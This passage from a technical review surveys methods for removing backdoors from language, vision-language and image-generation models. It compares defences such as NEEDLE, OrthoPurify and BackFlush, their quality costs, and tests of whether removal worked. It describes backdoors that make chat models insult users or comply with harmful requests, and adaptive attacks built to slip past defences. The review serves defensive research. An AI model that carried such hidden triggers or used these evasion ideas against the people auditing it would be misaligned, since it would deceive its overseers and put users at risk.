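NEEDLE also worked on a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, reducing the ASR for the insult backdoor from 100% to 0.5%. When the attacker had trained all the weights instead of a low-rank adapter, the ASR after the edit was 5% on Gemma and 2% on Qwen.

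Choosing which layers to edit involves a tradeoff. Editing all 34 layers of Gemma eliminated the insult backdoor and limited the rise in harmful answers to 2.1 points, but increased capability loss from 0.2% to 4.1%.

### Finding the direction without the trigger

OrthoPurify, by Yang and colleagues, doesn't require the trigger. It is for vision-language models, in which an adapter converts image features into vectors that a language model can use. Unlike a LoRA adapter, this adapter is a permanent part of the model. The attacker plants the backdoor while fine-tuning the adapter, and the defender has the adapter's original pretrained weights and a few clean examples.

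The defender subtracts the pretrained weights from the suspect weights to get the update ΔW, which contains everything the adapter learned during fine-tuning. The defender then trains a fresh copy of the pretrained adapter for eight steps on 64 clean examples and computes its update the same way. Yang and colleagues found that the main directions of the update settle within about two steps, although eight are far too few to finish training.

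A singular value decomposition gives the ten most important input directions in the suspect update and in the clean one. The defender pairs each direction in one set with the closest available direction in the other and measures the angles between them, called principal angles. Suppose the suspect update has main directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the clean one has (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The angles are 0° and 90°, so (0, 1, 0) is the suspicious direction.

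In practice, most angles were below 30°, while a few were above 70°. OrthoPurify collects the directions with angles above 50° into a matrix D and removes them from the update:

W′ = W − ΔW DDᵀ

NEEDLE stops a matrix from producing output along a direction, while OrthoPurify stops the fine-tuning update from responding to certain input directions and leaves the pretrained weights unchanged.

Yang and colleagues tested six attacks on two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Each attack aimed to make the model output a fixed phrase, either in place of the normal answer or within it. The table gives the average ASR over the six attacks. CLP is a defence that prunes channels with unusually large weights.

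| Model and task | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Adversarial neuron pruning | CLP | OrthoPurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, captions | 96.0% | 82.6% | 26.9% | 53.4% | 32.0% | 0% |
| LLaVA, questions | 97.5% | 95.6% | 47.2% | 53.2% | 49.8% | 0% |
| Qwen, captions | 99.1% | 51.2% | 43.7% | 99.1% | 97.6% | 0% |
| Qwen, questions | 99.0% | 16.9% | 51.9% | 98.6% | 97.7% | 0% |

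OrthoPurify removed the backdoor in all 24 cases, and the repair took 46 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Normal performance usually changed little, but for one attack on LLaVA, the question-answering score fell from 70.2 to 61.4. The method also lowered the score of a backdoor-free LLaVA model from 71.0 to 66.9, so using it as a routine precaution can make a clean model worse.

The clean examples don't have to match the attacker's data closely. The attack success rate still fell to zero when the defender used different images, shorter captions or a different task, although caption quality sometimes got worse.

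The need for pretrained weights is a stricter limit. Like Fine-Mixing, OrthoPurify can't remove a backdoor that was already in them.

An attacker who knows the method can also hide the suspicious angles. Yang and colleagues tested this by penalizing changes outside the clean directions during backdoor training. At the default threshold of 50°, the ASR stayed above 91% for every penalty that left the backdoor working. Lowering the threshold to 20° reduced the ASR to zero, with little loss of caption quality in most cases. A defender who suspects such an attack could lower the threshold until normal performance starts to fall.

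### Is a backdoor really low-dimensional?

Both methods assume that a backdoor depends on a small number of directions. Some of the best evidence for this comes from image classifiers. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) used known triggers to find one direction in each of 33 backdoored models. Projecting it out of the weights reduced the average ASR from 97.7% to 6.7% and lowered clean accuracy by less than a percentage point. However, the edited models correctly classified only 65% of triggered images, compared with 82% of clean ones. Part of this gap may be due to the trigger distorting the image.

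One direction was not enough to remove the backdoor on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, when the trigger was a faint pattern blended across the whole image. Each patch of the image contains a different part of the pattern, so no single feature in the early layers represents the whole trigger. The model combines these parts only in later layers. A distributed trigger can therefore have a simpler representation in later layers than in early ones.

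Yang and colleagues found that their backdoors used more than one direction. OrthoPurify removed three to seven, depending on the attack. Removing the same number at random left an average attack success rate of 37% to 71%, so it matters which directions the defender chooses. Keeping only the suspicious directions of the update produced a weak backdoor, which suggests that the attack also relies on directions used for the normal task.

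A direction that distinguishes triggered prompts may not be the one that causes the bad output. *LLM Forensics* (2026) makes this distinction in language models whose backdoor switches the output from English to another language. A feature that responds to the trigger can help an auditor detect it, but editing that feature may not change the model's behaviour. NEEDLE's tests are consistent with this, as the plain edit left Gemma's ASR at 100% when the direction was estimated from the last token of the prompt, but reduced it to 5.5% when the direction was estimated from the whole response.

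The effect of an edit also depends on the layer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a Latin trigger that makes a model switch from English to French. In the middle layers, the trigger's signal is at right angles to the direction that normally represents the language, but the final layer processes the two in the same way. An edit in the middle layers could in principle remove only the backdoor, but an edit near the output might also damage the model's ordinary French.

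### Several triggers in one model

Removing one direction from a model with several backdoors may leave the others working. Let b₁ and b₂ be the directions for two backdoors, each of length 1, with cosine similarity c. Projecting out b₁ leaves a vector of length √(1 − c²) from b₂, so if c = 0.6, 80% of the second signal remains. A defender who knows both triggers can remove both directions by replacing the weight matrix W with W − BBᵀW, where the columns of B are perpendicular, have length 1 and span b₁ and b₂. B does not account for triggers the defender doesn't know about.

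*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) suggests that backdoors may share directions. Its experiment adds two known triggers to a language model that already has a backdoor. The triggers' activations follow different paths through the middle layers but cluster together in the final layer. The evidence is a two-dimensional plot, which can make clusters look tighter than they are.

Other experiments show that the overlap is only partial. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied eight backdoors in six language models, each backdoor with its own three-word trigger. They removed one backdoor at a time by training the model to ignore its trigger, then tested the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French, as did removing the backdoors that changed capitalization. But two backdoors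 that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", kept working almost every time after the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds. Ordinary training on clean text did not suppress any of the backdoors.

Bouger and colleagues' results make it unlikely that every backdoor in a model uses the same direction, but they don't directly test NEEDLE or OrthoPurify because they come from training instead of projection. NEEDLE's tests had one trigger per model, and OrthoPurify's test with three targets also used a single trigger.

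*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) identifies a subspace, shared by several backdoors, that seems to switch the model between modes of behaviour. The subspace doesn't capture inductive backdoors, in which a model generalises from its training examples to a broader association that affects unrelated questions. These backdoors have no fixed trigger to compare with ordinary prompts, so a defender would struggle even to estimate their direction.

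When several inputs lead to the same internal direction, editing that direction has an advantage over training against one trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) found that image classifiers could stop responding to the original trigger while other patterns still activated the same backdoor more than 90% of the time.

None of these experiments edited a GAN or a diffusion model. The projection can be applied to any matrix, but a diffusion model uses the same weights at every denoising step, and a direction estimated at one noise level may not match the direction the backdoor uses at another.

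## What does sanitising cost in normal output quality, and how is that measured?

Almost every sanitising method has a setting that controls how much of the model it changes. For pruning, this is the share of units removed; for fine-tuning, the learning rate and number of steps; and for merging, the clean model's share of the merge. Each value produces a different repaired model, with its own attack success rate (ASR) and quality on normal inputs. Plotting ASR against quality for these models gives a trade-off curve. The pruning results for graph diffusion models show part of one.

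The curve runs from the untouched suspect model to a network so heavily altered that it produces neither the target nor anything useful. Any method can reach an ASR of zero if the defender accepts enough damage, so a low ASR means little without the matching quality score.

The vision-language tests by Yang and colleagues include some extreme cases. The scores below are for answering questions about images, and higher is better.

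| Model and attack | Defence | ASR before → after | Score before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Blended | Clean fine-tuning | 97.5% → 0.2% | 83.6 → 8.7 |
| LLaVA, ISSBA | Adversarial neuron pruning | 99.2% → 0.2% | 66.4 → 18.0 |
| LLaVA, VLOOD | Adversarial neuron pruning | 99.4% → 99.0% | 70.2 → 0.1 |
| LLaVA, BadNet | OrthoPurify | 92.3% → 0% | 76.9 → 77.5 |

Blended lays a faint Hello Kitty picture over the whole image, ISSBA embeds a short, invisible text string in it, and VLOOD and BadNet use a small patch. Judged by attack success rate (ASR) alone, clean fine-tuning against Blended looks like a complete success. Over all six attacks, clean fine-tuning cut Qwen's average ASR on this task to 16.9%, but it also cut the average score from 84.1 to 48.5. The result was worse against VLOOD, where the model lost nearly all its ability to answer questions and kept the backdoor.

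Two repairs with the same attack success rate (ASR) can reduce normal output quality by different amounts. In a test on LLaVA's image captions, Yang and colleagues removed four directions from the weights to disable WaNet, an attack that warps the image slightly. They measured caption quality with CIDEr, which scores a caption by the word sequences it shares with human-written captions of the same image. The ASR fell to zero whether they removed the four suspicious directions or the four closest to clean training, but CIDEr was 126.2 in the first case and 110.3 in the second.

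Testing a method at a single setting can also understate how well it works. Yang and colleagues report one perturbation size and one pruning threshold for adversarial neuron pruning. On Qwen's captions, pruning left the ASR unchanged to two decimal places for all six attacks. That might mean the method can't work on this model, or only that the threshold was wrong. For their own method, they varied four settings on LLaVA. The ASR was zero for any angle threshold from 30° to 70°, but several attacks survived when they compared three directions instead of ten. A similar sweep for the competing methods would make the comparison more convincing.

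### Stopping when quality starts to fall

A defender who doesn't have the trigger can't plot the curve and has to rely on a stopping rule that limits how far quality may fall. For their fine-pruning baseline, Yang and colleagues tried pruning ratios from 10% to 95% and chose the highest one that left normal performance no more than 2.5% below its starting value. They then fine-tuned the pruned model for two epochs on 1,000 clean examples.

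The next table gives the results for LLaVA's captions. TrojVLM, like VLOOD, inserts the attacker's phrase into an otherwise normal caption.

| Attack | CIDEr before → after | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 121.5 → 129.1 | 0.6% |
| VLOOD | 117.4 → 128.4 | 0.8% |
| TrojVLM | 107.7 → 110.1 | 3.7% |
| ISSBA | 126.7 → 129.8 | 17.0% |
| WaNet | 121.5 → 126.9 | 52.3% |
| Blended | 130.0 → 128.9 | 86.9% |

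All six finished models are within the 2.5% limit, and five score higher than before, yet the ASR ranges from under 1% to 87%. A defender with only the CIDEr scores could not tell that the BadNet repair worked and the Blended one failed. The limit is a convention about how much damage is acceptable and is unrelated to where the backdoor is.

The rule also applies to the pruned model before fine-tuning, so the finished model can fall well outside the limit. On the question-answering task, LLaVA's score under the BadNet attack fell from 76.9 to 65.4, a drop of 15%. Clean fine-tuning alone lowered it to 67.1, so fine-tuning probably caused most of the drop. A defender should check the limit again after fine-tuning.

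A tight limit needs a large test set. For a score of 76.9, a 2.5% drop is 1.9 points. Yang and colleagues evaluated their main results on 512 images. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of such a score is

√(0.77 × 0.23 / 512) ≈ 0.019

or 1.9 points, as large as the permitted drop. Testing both models on the same images reduces the noise, but a defender could still stop too early or too late by chance.

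### What pruning can do to rare cases

An average can also hide where the loss falls. If 2% of the test questions are about road signs, a model could get all of them wrong and stay within the limit, as long as it did as well as before on the rest.

Fine-pruning makes this kind of loss more likely because it ranks units by average activation. Suppose one unit has an activation of 5 on 1% of clean inputs and 0 on the rest, while another has an activation of 0.1 on every input. Their averages are 0.05 and 0.1, so fine-pruning removes the specialised unit first, even though it may be the only one that detects some unusual kind of image.

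Recording each unit's highest activation as well as its average would help distinguish a unit that responds only to rare clean inputs from one that only the trigger activates, which should stay near zero on all clean inputs. The defender would still need clean data that include the rare cases. Yang and colleagues report one average score per task, so we can't tell from their results whether fine-pruning damaged these models' output in rare cases.

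### What FID leaves out

FID reduces each set of images to the mean and covariance of its features, and losing a rare kind of image barely changes either. As an illustration with one feature, suppose 99% of real images have values centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the other 1% are a distinct type centred on 3, with the same spread. If a repaired generator stops producing the rare type, the mean falls by 0.03 and the standard deviation falls from 1.044 to 1. The contribution to FID is

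0.03² + 0.044² ≈ 0.003

If the generator kept the rare type but shifted every image by a tenth of a standard deviation, the contribution would be 0.1² = 0.01, more than three times as much. FID therefore rises more when all images change slightly than when the generator loses a type that makes up one image in a hundred.

The score also depends on how many images the defender uses. Even when two sets come from the same distribution, their means differ by chance. If C is the covariance matrix and the sets contain n₁ and n₂ images, the expected size of the first term in FID is

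Tr(C)/n₁ + Tr(C)/n₂

instead of zero. A score from 2,000 images therefore isn't comparable with one from 50,000. The standard Inception layer has 2,048 features, so a covariance matrix estimated from 2,048 images, the number An and colleagues used for *Elijah*, can't describe variation in every direction. Using the same number of images before and after a repair removes most of the bias, but not necessarily all of it, because the repair can change C.

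The score also depends on the feature network. The standard Inception network learned its features from photographs of everyday objects, so they may be a poor guide to defects in medical scans or drawings. A defect that doesn't affect the features won't affect the score. Scores calculated with different networks aren't comparable.

Precision and recall separate two problems that FID combines. In the common version, one draws a region around each real image in feature space, reaching as far as its nearest few neighbours, and does the same for each generated image. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside the regions around real ones, and it drops when images become unrealistic. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside the regions around generated ones, and it drops when the generator stops producing some kinds of image.

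Recall changes little when a model loses a rare type of image, since losing a type that makes up 1% of the data lowers it by only about one percentage point. A more sensitive test is to classify the generated images and count each type. If a type normally makes up 1% of output, the chance of seeing none in 300 images is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so its absence from a sample that size would be a warning. For a type that makes up 0.1%, the defender needs about 3,000 images to get the same 5% chance. The test covers only types listed in advance.

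### When the suspect model is the yardstick

When a defender calculates expected distortion using the suspect model as the reference, an unrepaired model gets a perfect score of zero. A repair also scores better if it preserves any damage that the attack did to normal behaviour.

The VLOOD attack clearly damaged one of the Qwen models that Yang and colleagues tested, reducing its CIDEr score to 24.97, while other backdoored Qwen models scored between about 66 and 79. OrthoPurify left the score at 25.03, so the repair did no harm relative to the suspect model, but the repaired model still described images badly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that in practice people would reject such a visibly damaged model before using it. In a LLaVA model backdoored with TrojVLM, OrthoPurify raised the score from 107.7 to 130.1. A measure of distance from the suspect model would count the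 changed captions as harm.

Language models have a similar problem with refusals. In *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) planted five kinds of backdoor in each of four chat models to make them comply with harmful requests. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded. For the backdoored models, this is an average over the five backdoors.

| Model | Original, no trigger | Original, trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger |
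|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 21% | 26% | 33% | 84% |
| Llama-2-13B | 11% | 16% | 10% | 90% |
| Llama-3-8B | 34% | 32% | 36% | 84% |
| Mistral-7B | 84% | 83% | 58% | 89% |

The backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B also seem to comply more often without the trigger, 33% of the time compared with 21% for the original. A repair that preserved this behaviour exactly would also preserve the loss of safety. The evidence is weak, though, because the test may have used only 19 requests. The original model's rates of 21.05% and 26.32% match 4 and 5 successes out of 19.

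Before it was backdoored, the Mistral model complied with 83% of requests containing the trigger. Restoring a backdoored copy to its original behaviour would therefore leave an "attack success rate" of about 83%. Reducing the rate to zero would take extra safety training, which is a different task from removing a backdoor. To know what rate to aim for, a defender needs the rate for the clean model, or at least for a similar one.

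### What text scores leave out

For a passage of N tokens, a language model's perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token))

where p(token) is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. When Rachapudi and colleagues merged a backdoored Mistral model with several others, its perplexity on children's stories rose from 5.73 to 15.12. This means that the typical probability of the correct token, calculated as a geometric mean, fell from 17% to 7%.

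A perplexity score reflects only the kind of text it was measured on. A repair could make a model worse at refusing harmful requests or writing code without changing its perplexity on children's stories, which contain neither. Averaging several benchmarks tests more abilities, but gains can cancel losses. If one of five scores falls by 10 points and the other four each rise by 2.5, the average doesn't change. General benchmarks also may not measure safety. In tests by Kim and colleagues, overwriting raised Qwen's average benchmark score, but the model also gave harmful answers more often.

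Scores based on matching reference answers also depend on style. Before any defence, Qwen had lower CIDEr scores than LLaVA, which Yang and colleagues attribute to Qwen writing longer captions than the short reference ones. Fine-tuning on the reference captions can raise the score by teaching a model their style. Clean fine-tuning raised LLaVA's CIDEr under the BadNet attack from 121.5 to 134.6, the highest score of any defence against that attack, while the attack success rate stayed at 98.4%.

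OrthoPurify even raised the CIDEr caption score of a LLaVA model that had no backdoor, from 125.2 to 133.1, so a change of eight points in the other tests may not result from removing a backdoor either. Asking people to compare the captions directly would better show whether they had improved.

### Losing the owner's watermark

Some losses don't affect output quality at all. Merging a model with clean weights can destroy its watermark, and Rachapudi and colleagues checked whether other methods do the same. They also introduced their own method, BackFlush, which aims to remove an unknown backdoor and keep the watermark. It has two stages:

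1. Train the suspect model on ordinary data, together with an extra set of harmless questions and answers that it hasn't learned.
2. Make the model unlearn the extra set, while continuing to train it on the ordinary data.

The idea is that unlearning the extra set also disrupts the backdoor. Rachapudi and colleagues observed this in experiments but don't derive it from theory. They tried two ways of unlearning. With gradient ascent, the model's error on the extra set can rise without limit, so the changes can become large. Their alternative rotates the model's internal representation of those examples until it points the opposite way. If h is the current representation and h₀ is the one at the start of the second stage, the loss is

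1 − cos(h, −h₀)

This value starts at 2, when h and h₀ are the same, and falls to 0 when h points in the opposite direction from h₀. In their test, it approached 0 within 100 batches.

The table gives the range of results on Mistral, Llama and Qwen models. BEEAR searches for harmful changes to the model's internal vectors and trains the model to resist them. Locphylax, the method from *Backdoor Collapse*, plants known triggers in the model and then removes them. SANDE learns a substitute trigger for an assumed harmful output and trains the model to stop responding to it. W2SDefense distils a clean model into the suspect one.

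| Method | ASR | Perplexity | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93–99% | 5.5–5.8 | Kept |
| BEEAR | 30–33% | 10.0–11.3 | Kept |
| Locphylax | 13–27% | 8.7–10.6 | Kept |
| SANDE | 47–57% | 9.2–13.1 | Lost |
| W2SDefense | 44–60% | 10.2–11.6 | Lost |
| BackFlush, gradient ascent | 1.4–2.3% | 9.2–11.4 | Lost |
| BackFlush, rotation | 0.7–1.0% | 6.1–7.3 | Kept |

The rotation version had the lowest ASR and the smallest increase in perplexity, and it kept the watermark on all three models. Rachapudi and colleagues attribute these results to the limited size of the rotation loss, which is plausible because that is the main difference from the gradient-ascent version.

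The paper's watermark results for BEEAR and Locphylax conflict with a summary table elsewhere in it, which lists both as failing to preserve watermarks. Each check also gives only a yes or no, so a method could weaken a watermark considerably and still pass.

A backdoor and a watermark both pair a secret trigger with a fixed response, so it is unclear why the method would remove the backdoor but not the watermark. If the watermark survives because of how the owner planted it, an attacker might be able to plant a backdoor that survives in the same way. Rachapudi and colleagues tested typing errors, repeated words, phrases and patterns as triggers, but not a backdoor modelled on the watermark.

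How much a lost watermark matters depends on who repairs the model. An owner loses a way to prove where copies of the model came from. A company that downloaded the model may not notice the loss, but it could breach its licence if the terms forbid removing the watermark. The same methods would also let someone strip the watermark from a stolen model that never had a backdoor.

### Testing several defences under one protocol

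Most of the figures so far come from groups testing their own methods on attacks and models they chose themselves. A shared benchmark fixes these choices in advance. For diffusion models, *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines nine attacks and four defences. The attacks cover five kinds of target, which would normally need different success measures, so it also uses a multimodal language model, which accepts images and text, to judge the results uniformly.

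Their results for T2IShield, a defence for text-to-image models, show why ASR and normal performance should be considered together. The reported drops are as large as the undefended scores on both clean and triggered prompts. Taken literally, this means the defence removed the backdoor but also reduced accuracy on ordinary prompts to zero. Either the defence made the model useless at the setting they tested, or the table contains a mistake. It would be worth repeating the test at several settings before concluding anything about the method.

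For language models, *BackdoorLLM* covers eight attacks, seven defences and six model architectures in over 200 experiments. Li and colleagues conclude that existing defences are largely ineffective, particularly against backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. Their conclusion is much more pessimistic than those of the papers that introduced individual defences. For harmful requests, part of the difference could come from how the defences are measured, since removing a backdoor from a model like Mistral can't reduce the attack success rate below what it was before the backdoor was added.

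Zeng and colleagues reported that BEEAR reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to below 1%, but Rachapudi and colleagues found a rate of 30% to 33% when they retested it. Both results could be correct, because the tests used different backdoors. BEEAR requires the defender to anticipate the harmful behaviour, and the retest included misinformation as well as hate speech and incitement to violence. The lower figure may apply when the defender guesses the behaviour well. Similarly, adversarial neuron pruning worked well on image classifiers but poorly on the vision-language models that Yang and colleagues tested.

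Both retests come from groups with a competing method, which they may have tuned more carefully than the others. Researchers with no defence of their own avoid that bias when they run a benchmark, but they still have to choose settings for every method.

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests two defences, CROW and CleanGen, on Llama-2 models with backdoors that make them produce biased text. It reports separately how well the backdoors resist the defences and how the defences affect normal output quality. The tests cover several poisoning rates, and the resistance tables include scores for a model without a backdoor, so readers can compare a repaired model with both a clean one and the backdoored version.

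### Data and computing time

The methods also differ in what they require from the defender. Yang and colleagues measured this for the BadNet attack on LLaVA's captions.

| Method | Clean examples | GPU time | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | 1,000 | 25 minutes | 98.4% |
| Fine-pruning | 1,000 | 29 minutes | 0.6% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 500 | 2.6 hours | 74.2% |
| CLP | 0 | None | 59.8% |
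| OrthoPurify | 64 | 46 seconds | 0% |

The slowest method left the backdoor working on three quarters of triggered images, so more computation didn't produce a better repair. OrthoPurify fitted on a single consumer GPU, while the other three GPU methods needed two. In a separate test on LLaVA, it reduced the attack success rate to zero with eight clean examples, but it is the only method in the table that also needs the original pretrained weights.

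Adversarial neuron pruning needed so much computing that Yang and colleagues gave it only 128 examples on Qwen instead of 500. The smaller sample may have contributed to its poor results there, so a method's computing needs can affect its measured success as well as its cost.

Some defences leave the weights unchanged and clean each input or internal signal while the model runs. This needs no upfront repair but slows every query. Yang and colleagues compared two of these defences, PurMM and CleanSight, with OrthoPurify, a one-time repair. They found that OrthoPurify took less total time than PurMM after 16 queries and less than CleanSight after 68. Against TrojVLM, PurMM left an attack success rate of 50.0% and CleanSight 11.7%, while OrthoPurify reduced it to zero. A company could still use a per-query defence while it prepares a repair, since this keeps the original weights intact for investigation.

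## How can a defender tell that the removal worked?

Researchers can test a repaired model with the trigger they planted, but a defender may have one known trigger, a rough reconstruction of one, or no trigger at all. The defender can still run several tests, but passing some of them is much stronger evidence that the backdoor is gone than passing others.

### Replaying the trigger

The easiest test is to give the repaired model the known trigger. If the target still appears, the repair has failed. If the output is normal, the model no longer responds to that trigger, but another one may still work, as An and colleagues found when they searched again after *Elijah*'s first updates.

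Removing a known backdoor is also weak evidence that an unknown one has gone. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tests a defence on a search retriever, a model that picks documents for a language model to read. Like Locphylax and the method of Iwahana and colleagues, the defence plants a backdoor and then removes it, in the hope that the original goes with it. On 512 training pairs, the retriever picked the planted backdoor's document 100% of the time after planting and never after removal, but the original backdoor persisted. Language models may behave differently from retrievers.

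A defender can learn more from the test by varying the trigger. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that when the trigger is a rule, such as a writing style, an attacker can keep producing new inputs that satisfy it. For a GAN whose trigger is a single noise vector, the defender can try nearby vectors. Rawat and colleagues did this with their attacked generators and saw the output switch quickly from a normal image to the target as the noise approached the trigger. A repair that only moved the small region of noise that produces the target could pass a test on the original vector.

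### Sampling ordinary output

A defender without the trigger can generate many outputs from ordinary inputs and look for the target. Rawat and colleagues generated a million images from each of their GANs and recorded the one closest to their target, the devil's face. They also used an optimiser to search for a closer match. The table gives squared distances from the target, so a smaller number means the image looks more like the devil's face.

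| Data and generator | Output on the trigger | Closest of a million samples | Closest found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, benign | n/a | 1,820.4 | 820.64 |
| MNIST, BAAAN | 0.143 | 1,824.3 | 0.0814 |
| MNIST, TrAIL | 0.156 | 882.0 | 0.0983 |
| MNIST, ReD | 0.008 | 1,814.1 | 0.0021 |
| MNIST, ReX | 0.407 | 1,814.1 | 815.51 |
| CIFAR10, benign | n/a | 1,078.2 | 263.19 |
| CIFAR10, BAAAN | 1.023 | 337.3 | 0.2179 |
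| CIFAR10, TrAIL | 2.261 | 857.1 | 0.5112 |
| CIFAR10, ReD | 0.0029 | 1,069.1 | 0.0024 |
| CIFAR10, ReX | 0.0030 | 1,078.2 | 362.50 |

Sampling was a poor way to detect the backdoors. For five of the eight attacked generators, the closest sample was almost the same distance from the target as the benign generator's closest sample. The other three produced samples closer to the target, but a defender would need a benign generator for comparison to notice the difference.

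The statistics explain why. Suppose each sample has a probability p of showing the target. The chance of seeing no targets in n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this to 0.05 with n equal to a million:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000,000) ≈ ln 20 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.000003

Finding no target images in a million samples shows only that the model produces them at a rate below about 3 in a million. A service that generates 10 million images a day could still produce about 30 target images a day.

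The true rate at which a backdoor produces its target can be far too low for sampling to detect. In Rawat and colleagues' example of a backdoor that responds to every noise vector with 128 positive entries, each random sample has a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of triggering it. The attacker can choose the noise vector and so needs only one sample, while a defender would need about 10³⁹ for a 95% chance of seeing the target once.

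Rawat and colleagues prove that ordinary noise has a nonzero chance of producing an abnormal output if the generator is continuous, the trigger is a possible noise vector and the target is some distance from every normal image. This is because noise vectors close enough to the trigger must give outputs close to the target. But the attacker can make this chance tiny by making the transition very abrupt or by putting the trigger where ordinary noise almost never falls. Their trigger, a vector of 100 entries that all equal 100, has length 1,000, while a typical draw of ordinary noise has length about 10.

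If the defender doesn't know the target either, they have to look for outputs that seem out of place. Rawat and colleagues suggest picking out the images furthest from any training image, or grouping the outputs into clusters and inspecting those furthest from every cluster's centre. Both methods work only if the sample contains an abnormal image.

Sampling is more useful when the trigger is an ordinary word. If the word appears in one prompt in 10,000, a defender who runs 30,000 logged prompts through the repaired model has about a 95% chance of testing the trigger at least once. The defender still has to recognise the bad output, which may be one unsafe line of code among many normal ones.

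### Searching for the target

An optimiser can search for an input that produces a known target instead of waiting for one to turn up. For a GAN, it looks for the noise vector z that minimises

‖G(z) − y‖²

where y is the target image. Rawat and colleagues started the search from five random points. It found the devil's face in all six generators attacked with BAAAN, TrAIL or ReD, including those where a million samples had shown nothing unusual.

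The search missed ReX in both GANs. In the MNIST generator, the closest image it found was 815.5 from the target, almost the same as the 820.6 for the benign generator, even though the trigger produced an image only about 0.4 away. On CIFAR10, the closest image was 362.5 from the target for the ReX generator and 263.2 for the benign one, so the ReX generator looked cleaner. These are the worst results over several triggers, because Rawat and colleagues assume that the attacker will choose the trigger that is hardest to find. The search may have done better on some of the others.

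They suspect that the split between the original weights and ReX's added weights leaves the optimiser with gradients close to zero. The search worked better when they set it to maximise the activity of the added weights, but a defender would have to know which weights those were. The ordinary search did find ReX's target in a variational autoencoder, a smaller type of generator, perhaps because a smaller model gives the optimiser a smoother surface.

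A failed search can mean that the backdoor is gone or that the optimiser got stuck. Running the same search on an unrepaired copy of the model helps distinguish the two. If the search finds the target there but not in the repaired model, the repair probably had some effect. If it finds the target in neither, the defender has learned very little. The repair could also have made the search harder without removing the backdoor, so the defender should check that the repaired model's gradients haven't vanished or become erratic.

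No single check in Rawat and colleagues' tests caught every attack. Inspecting the weights exposed ReX in the smaller GANs, where the search had failed, while the search found the attacks that left the weights looking normal. In StyleGAN, ReX left no visible pattern in the weights, so apparently only the search could find the backdoor.

### Searching for a trigger again

A defender can run trigger inversion on the repaired model without knowing what output the attacker wanted. In a diffusion model, though, finding a trigger doesn't by itself show that the backdoor survived, because clean diffusion models have natural triggers too.

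In Diff-Cleanse, Jiang and colleagues use a search that penalises patterns producing images with entropy below 0.1 (almost blank) or above 8.5 (close to random noise). Without this penalty, detection accuracy fell from 100% to 65% on the BadDiff test, from 97% to 51% (about chance) on VillanDiff and from 100% to 75% on TrojDiff. In the failed cases, the search had settled on patterns that produced plain colours or noise.

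The screen relies on the attacker's target being a recognisable picture, so it might miss a backdoor whose target is a plain black square. It could also miss a damaged backdoor, since a repaired model may respond to the old trigger with a smear that no longer resembles the target. The repair would still have failed, but the search could discard the old trigger as a natural trigger.

Natural triggers matter more after a repair, because they are all a search can find if the attacker's trigger is gone. When the search finds something, the defender should look at the images, compare them with what the same search finds in the unrepaired copy, and repeat the search on a clean model of the same design if one is available. A recognisable picture that does not belong in the training data is much stronger evidence of a surviving backdoor than a set of similar grey squares.

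Sometimes a detector flags a model without producing an image that shows the backdoor. Jiang and colleagues retested *Elijah* on face models that VillanDiff had attacked through fast samplers. It classified all the models correctly, but none of its reconstructed triggers produced the target. They note that a positive result is hard to trust without visible evidence. On latent diffusion models, *Elijah*'s accuracy was only 50%.

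How much a negative result means depends on how often the search finds a backdoor that is there. Suppose a repair fails 20% of the time and the search never raises a false alarm. In Truong and Le's tests with harder VillanDiff triggers, *PureDiffusion* detected 76% of the backdoored models and *Elijah* detected 8%. If those rates also held for failed repairs, the chance that a backdoor remains after a negative result would be

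0.2 × 0.24 / (0.2 × 0.24 + 0.8) ≈ 6%

for *PureDiffusion*. For *Elijah* it would be about 19%, hardly lower than before the test.

### Can brief retraining bring the backdoor back?

A repair may suppress a backdoor while leaving most of it in the weights. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024; not the group that designed CROW) test for this in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* by trying to teach the repaired model the backdoor again. A clean model should need a fair amount of training to learn the trigger. If the repaired model learns it much faster, the repair probably didn't remove the backdoor completely.

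They tested image classifiers on three datasets. After each repair, they trained the model for five epochs on 1,000 images, most of them clean. The set included less than 1% of the number of triggered images used to plant the backdoor. For a CIFAR10 model with 5% of its 50,000 training images poisoned, that is fewer than 25 triggered images.

The backdoor came back quickly after all five repair methods that didn't use the real trigger. These included adversarial neuron pruning and a fine-tuning method called FST, which were among the best available at the time. The average attack success rate (ASR) of models repaired with these two methods recovered by about 82 and 85 percentage points, respectively. Clean models given the same training kept a low ASR.

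Min, Qin and colleagues repaired backdoored models by training them on images that contained the real trigger but had the correct labels. In one set of CIFAR10 models, this reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 99.1% to 1.3%, and it was still only 2.2% after the retraining test. Repairing with a reconstructed trigger also gave a low ASR at first, but the ASR didn't stay as low after the retraining test. Testing with the trigger alone, without retraining, would have shown little difference between the two repairs.

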